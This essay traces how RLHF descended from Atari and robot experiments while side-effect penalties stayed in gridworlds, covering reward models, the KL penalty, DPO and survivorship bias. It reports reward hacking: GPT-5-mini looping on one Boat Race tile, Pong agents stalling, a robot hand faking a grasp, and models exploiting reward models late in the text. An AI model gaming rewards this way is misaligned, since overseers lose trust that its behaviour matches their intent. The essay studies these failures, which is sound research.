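# Why some toy alignment methods reached frontier models and others did not: selection effects and fair comparison

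## The contrast and the argument built on it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of its experimental work began in toy settings, small artificial environments such as simple games, where researchers can test methods cheaply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. Developers now use a descendant of that procedure to help train frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Other methods from the same years, especially penalties for causing side effects, mostly stayed in gridworlds, tiny environments made of squares on a grid. People draw opposite lessons from this contrast about which toy results deserve trust.

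### Agents, rewards and four methods

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. But somebody has to supply the reward, and one that is easy to write down can fail to match what its designer intended.

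A gridworld can show this on a few squares. In Boat Race, one of nine small environments in DeepMind's (2017) AI Safety Gridworlds suite, the designers want the agent to complete laps of a track, and they reward it for stepping onto arrow tiles along the way. When Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version to the language model GPT-5-mini, it ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile, which earned reward without moving it further round the track. For environments like this, the suite records both the agent's reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted.

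Language models acquire their abilities differently. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing, which makes it good at continuing a document but rather unreliable at answering questions helpfully. Post-training is what the developer does next to make the model useful. The online textbook RLHF Book describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as one of several components of post-training.

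Four methods figure in the contrast, and all of them respond to the difficulty of writing a good reward by hand.

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people judge which of two or more behaviours is better. A network called the reward model learns to predict those judgments, and its output then serves as the reward. RLHF is this method applied to language models.

A side-effect penalty, or impact measure, is a term subtracted from the task reward. It grows with how much the agent changes its surroundings or closes off future options, compared with a baseline that is often doing nothing. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who worked on several such penalties, explained the aim on the podcast AXRP in 2021 with the example of an agent that must cross a room with a vase in the middle. The agent should walk around the vase even though the task doesn't mention it.

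Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A second agent can then train on that reward.

In an assistance game, a human and a machine share one reward, which only the human knows at first. The machine has to act well while still inferring that reward from the human's actions.

These methods overlap more than the contrast assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games to alignment in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A year later, Christiano and colleagues noted that their own method could be seen as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. On that reading, the method that transferred is a special case of one that did not.

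### From 2008 to the present

Training from human judgment is much older than the Atari experiments. The chronology in the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* opens with TAMER, a 2008 system by Knox and Stone that learned a reward from people's scores of an agent's actions. Around 2011 and 2012, several groups turned to comparisons and rankings, working on small problems. Christiano and colleagues recount that Akrour and colleagues used continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom and small discrete tasks, with hand-coded features, while Wilson and colleagues drew their "human" answers from a statistical model. Inverse RL is older still, dating to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell.

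Most of this history took place between 2016 and 2020. CIRL appeared in 2016. The Atari and robot experiments followed in 2017, and their stated contribution was to scale learning from human feedback up to modern deep reinforcement learning. The gridworlds appeared that November. DeepMind ran two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow DQN, in the side-effects environment, and both took irreversible actions. DeepMind called the poor results unsurprising because the agents were not designed for the suite's problems. So the suite began as a collection of problems. Krakovna told AXRP that she saw its box-pushing world as the natural place to try out a penalty of her own.

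The two lines of work then diverged. Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to language models in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarisation in 2020, and by 2022 Ouyang and colleagues were using it to make models follow instructions. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, the most complex test of side-effect penalties that Krakovna could name was SafeLife, a richer environment than the early gridworlds. Results in SafeLife were encouraging, but even basic tests in more realistic environments, such as an agent walking around a simulated room with vases, did not yet exist.

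The gridworlds themselves are still used as tests. In 2026, Çağatan and Zhao rewrote the suite as text, ran four language models through it, and trained smaller models directly on some of the environments. They studied whether the models collect reward while failing at the hidden objective, not whether a side-effect penalty would help. This matters for the contrast because "gridworld research" can mean either the tests or the methods people tried on them, and researchers have applied the tests to language models even where they have not applied the methods.

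RLHF was first applied to language models eleven years after TAMER. A comparison made in 2013 would have listed preference learning among the ideas that worked only in small environments. The gridworld suite is not quite nine years old. Side-effect penalties won't necessarily reach frontier models later, and nine years probably count for more now than they did before 2017, because the field has more money and more people. Still, any judgment about which methods "stayed in gridworlds" applies only to the time it was made.

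### Who makes the argument

People have published parts of the argument, but a full statement that covers all four methods and draws an explicit lesson is hard to find. The version below is therefore a reconstruction.

The case against gridworlds is the better documented half of the contrast. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, an essay written in the GPT-3 period by someone at the funder Open Philanthropy in a personal capacity, sorts alignment research into conceptual work, "gridworlds and games", and mainstream safety work in machine learning. It then argues for a further kind, in which researchers take a large existing model that could outdo some group of people at a task such as giving health advice, and find out how to get that performance from it. The essay argues that this work "stands a greater chance of scaling up to more capable systems" than gridworlds and games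 do, because a large model is unwieldy and already more capable than its overseers in some respects, which forces researchers to deal with messy details and structural problems that a small environment would never have shown them. The essay also supports the older kinds of research.

The essay's own best example complicates its argument against toy settings. The essay describes the 2020 summarisation work as the closest thing to what it recommends, but that work descends from experiments on Atari games. A reader applying the essay's classification in 2017 would have put those experiments under "gridworlds and games". The essay may well be right that work on large models is the better bet now, but the history of RLHF is not straightforward evidence for that view.

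Defenders of small settings have made less use of that history than one might expect. Christiano and colleagues come closest, though they wrote before the outcome was known. They offered their results as the first evidence that learning from preferences could scale economically to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning, and as a step towards practical applications. Their forecast from games to something larger proved correct, and it counts for more than the same claim made in hindsight. But it was about one method, and they did not claim that results in games carry over in general.

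Toy research has two other defences, neither of which requires a gridworld method to reach a frontier model. Krakovna told AXRP that in small environments researchers know beforehand what a sensible agent should do, so flaws in a penalty are easy to spot. She also thought the work had clarified useful concepts, even if nobody ever built an impact measure into an advanced system. Çağatan and Zhao value gridworlds because they produce reward hacking (high reward without the intended result) on demand, whereas most recent cases were discovered after the fact in systems too large and too closed for controlled study. If toy research is meant to sharpen concepts or isolate a failure, the fate of side-effect penalties is poor evidence against it.

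### The argument in four premises

Put together, the reasoning that people take from the contrast runs as follows.

1. The methods started from comparable toy evidence. To test this one has to ask what the first experiments contained: which tasks, which learning algorithms, and whether real people or simulated ones gave the feedback.
2. Preference-based reinforcement learning transferred and succeeded. Transfer means that a method first shown in a toy setting comes into use, in recognisable form, in the training of frontier models. How much of the 2017 procedure survives in present training is one question, and whether its adoption solved the problem that motivated it is another.
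3. Developers tried the other methods, and the methods failed. The question here is whether anyone ran them on a frontier model at all. If nobody did, the methods are untested at scale, and that is a different condition from failure.
4. Some feature of the methods explains the difference. The test is whether one can name a feature that would have predicted the outcome beforehand, and whether it does better than explanations that lie outside the methods, such as who worked on them and with what resources.

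Therefore, the argument concludes, this feature tells us which toy results to trust.

Both defenders and critics of toy research can use this form of argument. A defender will say that preference-based reinforcement learning had the right feature, so good toy work can be recognised and is worth funding. A critic will say that gridworld methods lack the feature and that effort should go elsewhere. Both accept all four premises but disagree about how common the feature is.

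The learners in the two sets of experiments were of a similar standard, since A2C, one of the two agents that failed in DeepMind's side-effects environment, belongs to the same family of algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari. But the experiments had different purposes. The Atari work tested a proposed solution, with paid contractors answering the queries, on games that leading reinforcement-learning groups were then using to demonstrate their systems. Whether Atari was a toy setting depends on whether one compares it with the systems of 2017 or those of today.

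Four cases are too few to identify which feature explains why one method transferred and three did not. Any property that only the transferred method has will fit the record perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with technical merit. The effort of particular people is an obvious candidate. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* credits the 2020 summarisation work to Paul Christiano's leadership and guesses that a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality would otherwise have taken another year or so. The guess is informal and a year is not long, but it suggests that the date of a transfer, at least, can depend on who pushes for it, which a feature of the method would not capture.

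A further difficulty is how these four cases came to our attention. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the thing we want to study influences which cases we notice. Survivorship bias is the selection effect of drawing lessons from successes while the failures are missing or badly described. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied the damage on bombers that had returned from missions. He reasoned that hits were dangerous in the places where these bombers had few holes, because most aircraft hit there had not come back.

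The comparison includes preference-based reinforcement learning because it became famous, and side-effect penalties partly because they make a useful contrast. No comparison includes the toy methods that disappeared without a name, whatever features they had. Selection may also happen earlier, when researchers decide what to work on. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two imaginary researchers. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and stops or loses her funding. Bob takes on an easy one, has "toy but tangible outputs", and keeps his motivation and his grants. If the field works this way, published toy results lean towards easy problems before anyone asks which of them will scale. The passage describes a mechanism but doesn't count real projects, so the strength of this effect is unknown.

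## What carried over from preference-based reinforcement learning, part by part

Whether preference-based reinforcement learning transferred to frontier models depends on which parts must stay the same for it to count as the same method. If every part had to stay the same, no method would ever transfer, since no developer trains a language model with the exact program that learned Atari games in 2017. If the method only had to use people's judgments somehow in training, several rival systems that never became standard would also count, and the contrast with side-effect penalties would mostly disappear.

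A more useful standard is whether a later system keeps the part of the method that supported its original claim. Christiano and colleagues argued that learning a separate reward model cuts the human interaction needed by roughly three orders of magnitude, since the model can go on scoring behaviour that no person has watched. This reduction depends on three steps: collecting human comparisons of the learner's own behaviour, fitting a reward model to them, and running reinforcement learning on that model's output. A later system that takes all three steps uses the same method, even if its builders changed everything else, while one that skips a step uses only a related method.

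### Comparisons on small problems

By this standard, the method predates 2017. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with swarms of robots in mind. An expert can hardly write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can often tell a better performance from a worse one. The agent shows the expert a complete run, called a trajectory, and the expert says whether it beats the best run so far. The agent fits a utility function, a weighted sum of trajectory features, to these answers and uses it to pick the next policy to demonstrate.

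Akrour and colleagues describe an automatic procedure for building the features that needs no knowledge of the task, though Christiano and colleagues later called the features hand-coded. The procedure groups the agent's sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the share of time a run spends in each. Both test problems were small, with only two numbers describing the state. In one, a car has to reach the top of a mountain, and the numbers are its position and speed. In the other, the agent sets drug doses over a simulated twelve-month cancer treatment, and the numbers are tumour size and toxicity. A program did the ranking in place of a human expert. After about 15 rankings, the agent caught up with an inverse RL method that had started from an expert's demonstration.

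Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, shortened what the expert had to look at. Their learner produced two runs from the same starting state, each ten time steps long in most tasks, and the expert picked the one closer to the desired behaviour. Again a program gave the answers, by comparing each run with a target policy the researchers had designed by hand. The learner also chose its questions. In "query by disagreement", it drew two policies plausible given the answers so far, looked for a starting state from which they would behave differently, and asked the expert to compare their runs from that state. On four benchmark problems, they found that choosing questions actively could be substantially more efficient than choosing them at random.

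Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they took their basic approach from Akrour's group and their way of asking for feedback largely from Wilson's. They added deep neural networks, much harder tasks and feedback from real people.

### Scores instead of comparisons

In another branch of the field, real people were already scoring agents' behavior. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch an agent play Tetris and reward its moves as it made them. The agent learned to predict this feedback and chose the action it expected the trainer would reward most. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, reaching that level an order of magnitude faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer.

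TAMER looks only one action ahead, which works if the trainer's score for a move already accounts for its consequences. But it also assumes that the score doesn't depend on how well the agent has been doing, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that this assumption is false. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to cross a small grid without stepping on certain squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the same passable route. People rewarded the first step of that route when it was an improvement, giving it an average score of 9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50 if the dog had been bad before, compared with −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good.

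The algorithm that came out of this, COACH, treats a score as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its current policy afterwards, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy for the first action too. The advantage is positive when the action is better than what the agent usually does. COACH has no reward model and uses each score to adjust the policy directly. One of the researchers used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1 to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and taught it five behaviours in under two minutes each. On the same robot, TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages. One of these was to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. While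 learning about the cylinder, TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach at once, but TAMER cannot apply a reward to such a long stretch of past behaviour.

TAMER and COACH were both extended to larger problems. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) gave TAMER a deep neural network and trained it on the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. After fifteen minutes of human feedback, the agent often outscored its own trainers, in a game where leading reinforcement-learning systems did poorly after days of training. Warnell and colleagues pointed out that their agent needed a few thousand time steps and an ordinary laptop, whereas Christiano and colleagues' method needed about 10 million simulator steps and powerful hardware. *Deep Reinforcement Learning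 from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) similarly extended COACH to tasks in the 3D game Minecraft.

In late 2017 there were two ways of training an Atari player from human feedback with deep learning. The one that did not become standard needed fewer resources, but it had been tested on only one game, while the other had been tested on seven games and eight simulated robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues objected that COACH learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, which seemed infeasible for games that take thousands of hours of play to master. Their objection to TAMER was milder because it does learn a model of the feedback. They noted that it had been used on much simpler tasks, where an agent could find a good policy fairly quickly.

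### The 2017 procedure

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acted in the game or simulator and trained on predicted rewards. In the second, the system took pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. In the third, the reward model trained on the person's answers and passed its updated predictions back to the policy.

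Each clip lasted between one and two seconds. The instructions told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen", and to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it. Contractors could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't tell. The system discarded the pairs they couldn't judge.

The reward model has to turn these choices into numbers. It predicts a reward for every time step, and the predictions for a clip add up to a total: R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons, converts the totals into a probability:

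P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the model predicts that a person will choose the first clip with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference between them matters. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the reward, so Christiano's group rescaled the predictions before training the policy on them.

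Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. It does so by minimising a loss, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(first preferred) + μ₂ log P(second preferred)]

The pair (μ₁, μ₂) records the person's answer as (1, 0) if they chose the first clip, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (½, ½) for a tie. In the example, choosing the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing the second adds 1.31, so an answer to which the model gave a low probability changes it more. Because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

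Around this core they built several refinements:

- An ensemble. They trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the predictions.
- Active queries. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. This is close in spirit to query by disagreement.
- Online labels. They went on collecting comparisons throughout training, quickly at first and then more slowly, so that the reward model would see the new kinds of behaviour the policy discovered.

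The researchers trained the policy with standard algorithms, A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for the robots. They wanted algorithms that could cope with a learned reward that changes as new answers come in. They also hid clues about the goal by blacking out the score on the Atari screen and no longer telling the agent when it had lost a life or a robot had fallen over.

### What the experiments found

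Simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. When a program used the true reward to make 1,400 comparisons instead, the robots did slightly better than those trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the learned reward comes earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success.

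Atari was harder, and results varied between games, each of which used 5,500 human comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained with human feedback beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Most of these figures deserve some caution, since each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the researchers provided the feedback for two of the robot tasks.

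In the experiment that people remember, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright repeatedly. There is no standard reward for a backflip, and it isn't obvious how to write one. The robot learned from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves gave in less than an hour.

Human labelling was cheap enough to make the method practical. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimate that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage. The two clips in a comparison cover 50 time steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or about 0.5%, and the reward model scored the rest.

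They then removed parts of the system one at a time in an ablation study. Choosing queries by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, although active selection had looked clearly useful on the small benchmarks of Wilson and colleagues. Collecting labels throughout training mattered a great deal. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal and the policy exploited what was missing. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

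### From video clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to generating text instead of playing a game. The policy was now a language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A prompt replaced the game situation, and a short piece of generated text replaced the clip. People picked the best of four texts, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The formula changed very little, and the probability of choosing a text is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four rewards. With two texts, this is again the Bradley-Terry model.

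The largest change was the starting point. The Atari policies began by acting at random, whereas GPT-2 could already write. Ziegler's group built the reward model from the same network, with a new final layer that outputs a score, since it too has to understand language. And because the original model was worth preserving, they charged the policy for moving away from it. For a prompt x and a text y, the policy trains on

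R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave to it. The coefficient β sets the strength of the charge. Averaged over the texts that the new model writes, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This term is therefore known as the KL penalty.

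With β at 0.1, the value used for summarising news articles, a summary that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the original model loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, from its reward. This is a moderate penalty, because the researchers had scaled the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's texts. The KL penalty keeps the writing coherent and close to the kinds of text on which the reward model is still reliable. Like a side-effect penalty, it deducts reward for departing from a baseline, but it measures change in what the model writes rather than change in the world.

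Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier research on generating music and dialogue, not from the Atari work. They replaced the ensemble with a single reward model, and the active queries with random samples from the language model. They also switched the training algorithm to proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

The method needed little data to learn style. With 5,000 human choices, people preferred the new model's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerfulness and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. Four times as much data made no clear difference. Each training run covered 2 million generated texts, or about 400 for each of the 5,000 choices.

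Summarisation took 60,000 choices. Raters preferred the new model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts (a dataset called TL;DR) and 84% of the time for news articles. But the researchers called their models "smart copiers", because they mostly copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. Raters were instructed to penalise inaccuracy, but the instructions did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, so raters in a hurry may have favoured them. A simple program that copied the first three sentences did slightly better than the models.

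Online labels, which had helped in Pong, also helped with summarisation, the harder of the two kinds of task, but made no difference on the style tasks. The introduction to the 2019 paper reports that people preferred the summariser trained with online data 71% of the time on TL;DR, although the results table in the same paper gives 64% for TL;DR and 65% for news.

The researchers also found again that scores are awkward to use. An early version of their system asked people for ratings from 1 to 10, and the ratings drifted during training as people got used to the improving output, as one would expect from the virtual dog experiment. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person judges all the options at the same moment.

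Even where online labelling helped, it was hard to run. A bug in any part stopped the whole process, and the researchers often discovered careless labelling only after the reward model had trained on it. Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting comparisons in batches instead. The reward model would train on one batch and stay frozen while the policy trained, and the improved policy would then generate the samples for the next batch.

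### InstructGPT and its successors

InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied the method to a model the public could use. People first wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Then people ranked several answers to the same prompt, a reward model learned from the rankings, and PPO trained the language model against the reward model with a KL penalty. This procedure includes all three steps of the 2017 method. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about their training, treats the InstructGPT paper as the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. By 2022, preference-based reinforcement learning had therefore met the standard for transfer set out above.

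Since then, developers have adopted techniques that change or remove each of the three steps.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the reinforcement learning. It follows from a formula that Ziegler and colleagues had already used to check their results. For a given reward r and KL penalty β, the best possible policy is the original model reweighted by the reward:

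π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model for two answers to the same prompt. Only the difference between their rewards matters, and the term with Z(x) is the same for both, so it disappears. What remains is a probability that depends only on the two language models:

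P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log (π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)) − log (π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x))]))

If β is 0.1 and training has made y₁ 20 times as likely as before and y₂ one twentieth as likely, the bracket is about 6 and the probability is about 65%. A developer can adjust the language model to make people's recorded choices probable, with no separate reward model and no trial and error. Chalkidis notes that the developer Mistral trained a version of its Mixtral model this way. This approach keeps the comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula but omits a step, so it is related to the 2017 method but not the same.

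With AI feedback, the developer writes down what the model should aim for, and a language model, instead of a person, produces or judges responses according to those aims. Training can then proceed much as in RLHF. Many of the 2017 results already used a program instead of a person to answer the queries, but that program used the game's true reward. A language model applying written principles has no true reward to consult, and people now influence training mainly by writing the principles.

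Automatic checks replace the learned reward. If a maths problem has a known answer, or a piece of code has tests to pass, a program can verify the result and supply the reward. This is still reinforcement learning, but it uses no preferences. In a sense it takes the field back to before 2017, when agents trained on scores that a computer could calculate. Christiano and colleagues hid the score to show that agents could learn without it, but developers now use such scores wherever they are available.

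### Present practice

Chalkidis examined documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. He describes RLHF "or other similar techniques" as the standard way of aligning a model after pretraining, and finds that developers rely increasingly on model-generated data. For models that reason step by step before answering, this data now includes the reasoning itself, so developers don't have to collect examples written by people.

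OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 post, describes a more recent training pipeline. To test an unrelated idea, the researchers imitated the production training of a model similar to o4-mini. They followed pretraining with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on a mix of mathematics, coding and question answering. The post describes no training on human preferences, but the researchers deliberately left out safety training so that it would not obscure their results. It is therefore unclear from the post whether OpenAI still uses preference-based training for its products. The post does suggest that developers can treat reasoning skill and alignment as separate stages with different kinds of reward.

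The parts of the 2017 method have fared very differently:

| Part | Atari and robots, 2017 | Language, 2019 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Choice between two clips | Choice of the best of four texts | Kept; training on preferred and rejected responses is still common |
| Reward model | Separate network | Language model with a new final layer | Kept in RLHF; absent from direct preference optimisation and from automatic checks |
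| Ensemble | Three reward models | One reward model | Dropped in 2019 |
| Active queries | Pairs on which the ensemble disagreed | Random samples | Dropped in 2019 |
| Online labels | Prevented bizarre behaviour | Helped with summaries, made no difference to style | Changed; Ziegler and colleagues proposed batches |
| Reinforcement-learning step | A2C and TRPO | PPO with a KL penalty | Kept in RLHF and with automatic checks; absent from direct preference optimisation |
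| Human labeller | Contractors and the researchers | Contractors | Changed; models now supply a growing share of the data |

The three steps that define the 2017 paper's method carried over to language models, but two refinements, including active queries, did not. Toy experiments can therefore be a good guide to whether a method's central idea will carry over but a poor guide to whether its details will.

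It is harder to tell how much of the core remains in the newest models. Chalkidis finds that developers have been fairly open about how annotators record their preferences, but say little about who the annotators are, how they train them, or how they select prompts and filter data. He adds that in recent releases developers have stopped disclosing how they collect human feedback. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much of a current model's training signal comes from people, other models or automatic checks. A company could also be using ensembles or active queries without announcing it.

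## Adoption and solving the problem are different successes

The second premise of the argument claims both that preference-based reinforcement learning transferred and that it succeeded. The history of the method's parts supports the first claim. The second is harder to judge, because "succeeded" can mean that developers use the method, that it makes their models more useful, or that it solves the alignment problem for which researchers proposed it. A training method can be widely used and make models more useful without solving that problem.

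Adoption is the easiest success to establish. Chalkidis's survey covers the large developers, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) counts more than 200 models trained on one public preference dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022. But wide use is evidence that a method solves the problem only if developers would notice it failing and stop using it. They may also keep it because customers like the results.

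### Usefulness compared with imitation

The obvious alternative to RLHF is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two in 2020 on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained two models to imitate the summaries that posters had written, then trained one of them further with RLHF. Labellers preferred the RLHF model's summary to the poster's own 61% of the time. They preferred the supervised model's summary to the poster's own 43% of the time, although that model was ten times as large.

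That is a big difference, but the comparison favored RLHF. The supervised model was trained to imitate Reddit users, so its score of a little under 50% against them is about what one would expect. The RLHF model had also learned from tens of thousands of extra human judgments of the kind used in the final test.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gain on a much broader range of instructions. They started from models trained with supervised fine-tuning and set the average score at that point to zero, so any positive score is an improvement on imitation. Scores rose above zero at first, but a model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result leaves open the possibility that RLHF adds less as models improve.

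Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, has made modest claims for its usefulness. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he wrote that "imitation learning works nearly as well". A commenter found this baffling because ChatGPT had just succeeded and, in the commenter's view, differed from GPT-3 mainly in having RLHF. Christiano replied that he had seen direct comparisons between a supervised OpenAI model and its RLHF successor, and the effects were real but modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try. So RLHF makes models more useful, but how much more depends on the task and on the quality of the examples available for imitation.

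### What the method was for

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg to show how hard it is to write a good reward. They linked this difficulty to wider concerns about misalignment, and wrote that communicating our actual objectives would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". They wanted a method that non-experts could use for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it.

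The experiments met these two aims separately. Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm taught agents to play games and control robots, but a computer could already calculate the reward for those tasks. For the tasks without such a reward, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. Besides teaching the backflip, they used 800 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars. The Enduro agent did this much of the time but made mistakes when the background changed.

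Recognising good behaviour is also less reliable than it sounds. Gao and colleagues recall an example from OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work, in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. The method can therefore fail because the reward model misjudges what people would choose, or because people choose something other than what they want.

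### Reward over-optimisation

The gap between a reward model and the judgments it imitates leads to reward over-optimisation, where training past a certain point still raises the reward model's score but makes the behaviour worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Pong agents that learned only to prolong rallies were an early case.

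Measuring the effect with people would have taken a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores, the "gold" scores, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised language models against these smaller reward models while tracking the gold score.

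They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, the gold score R follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance, where all the improvement over supervised fine-tuning has been lost. Under the second formula, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reward model's own score keeps rising while the gold score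 falls.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than if it had been fitted to all the results afterwards.

They attribute the shortfall to two main causes, the first of which is noise. If half the variance in a reward model's scores is noise, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better. This simple kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks but can't make the gold score fall. The fall comes mostly from the second cause, answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. The researchers did see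 models trained in this setting produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. The KL penalty helped less. At a given distance from the original model, it raised the reward model's score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

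Fresh labels should help more. If k rounds of training each cover an equal share of the distance, and each starts with a new reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Going from one round to two adds about 0.69 × β × d, and adding the same amount again takes a total of four rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

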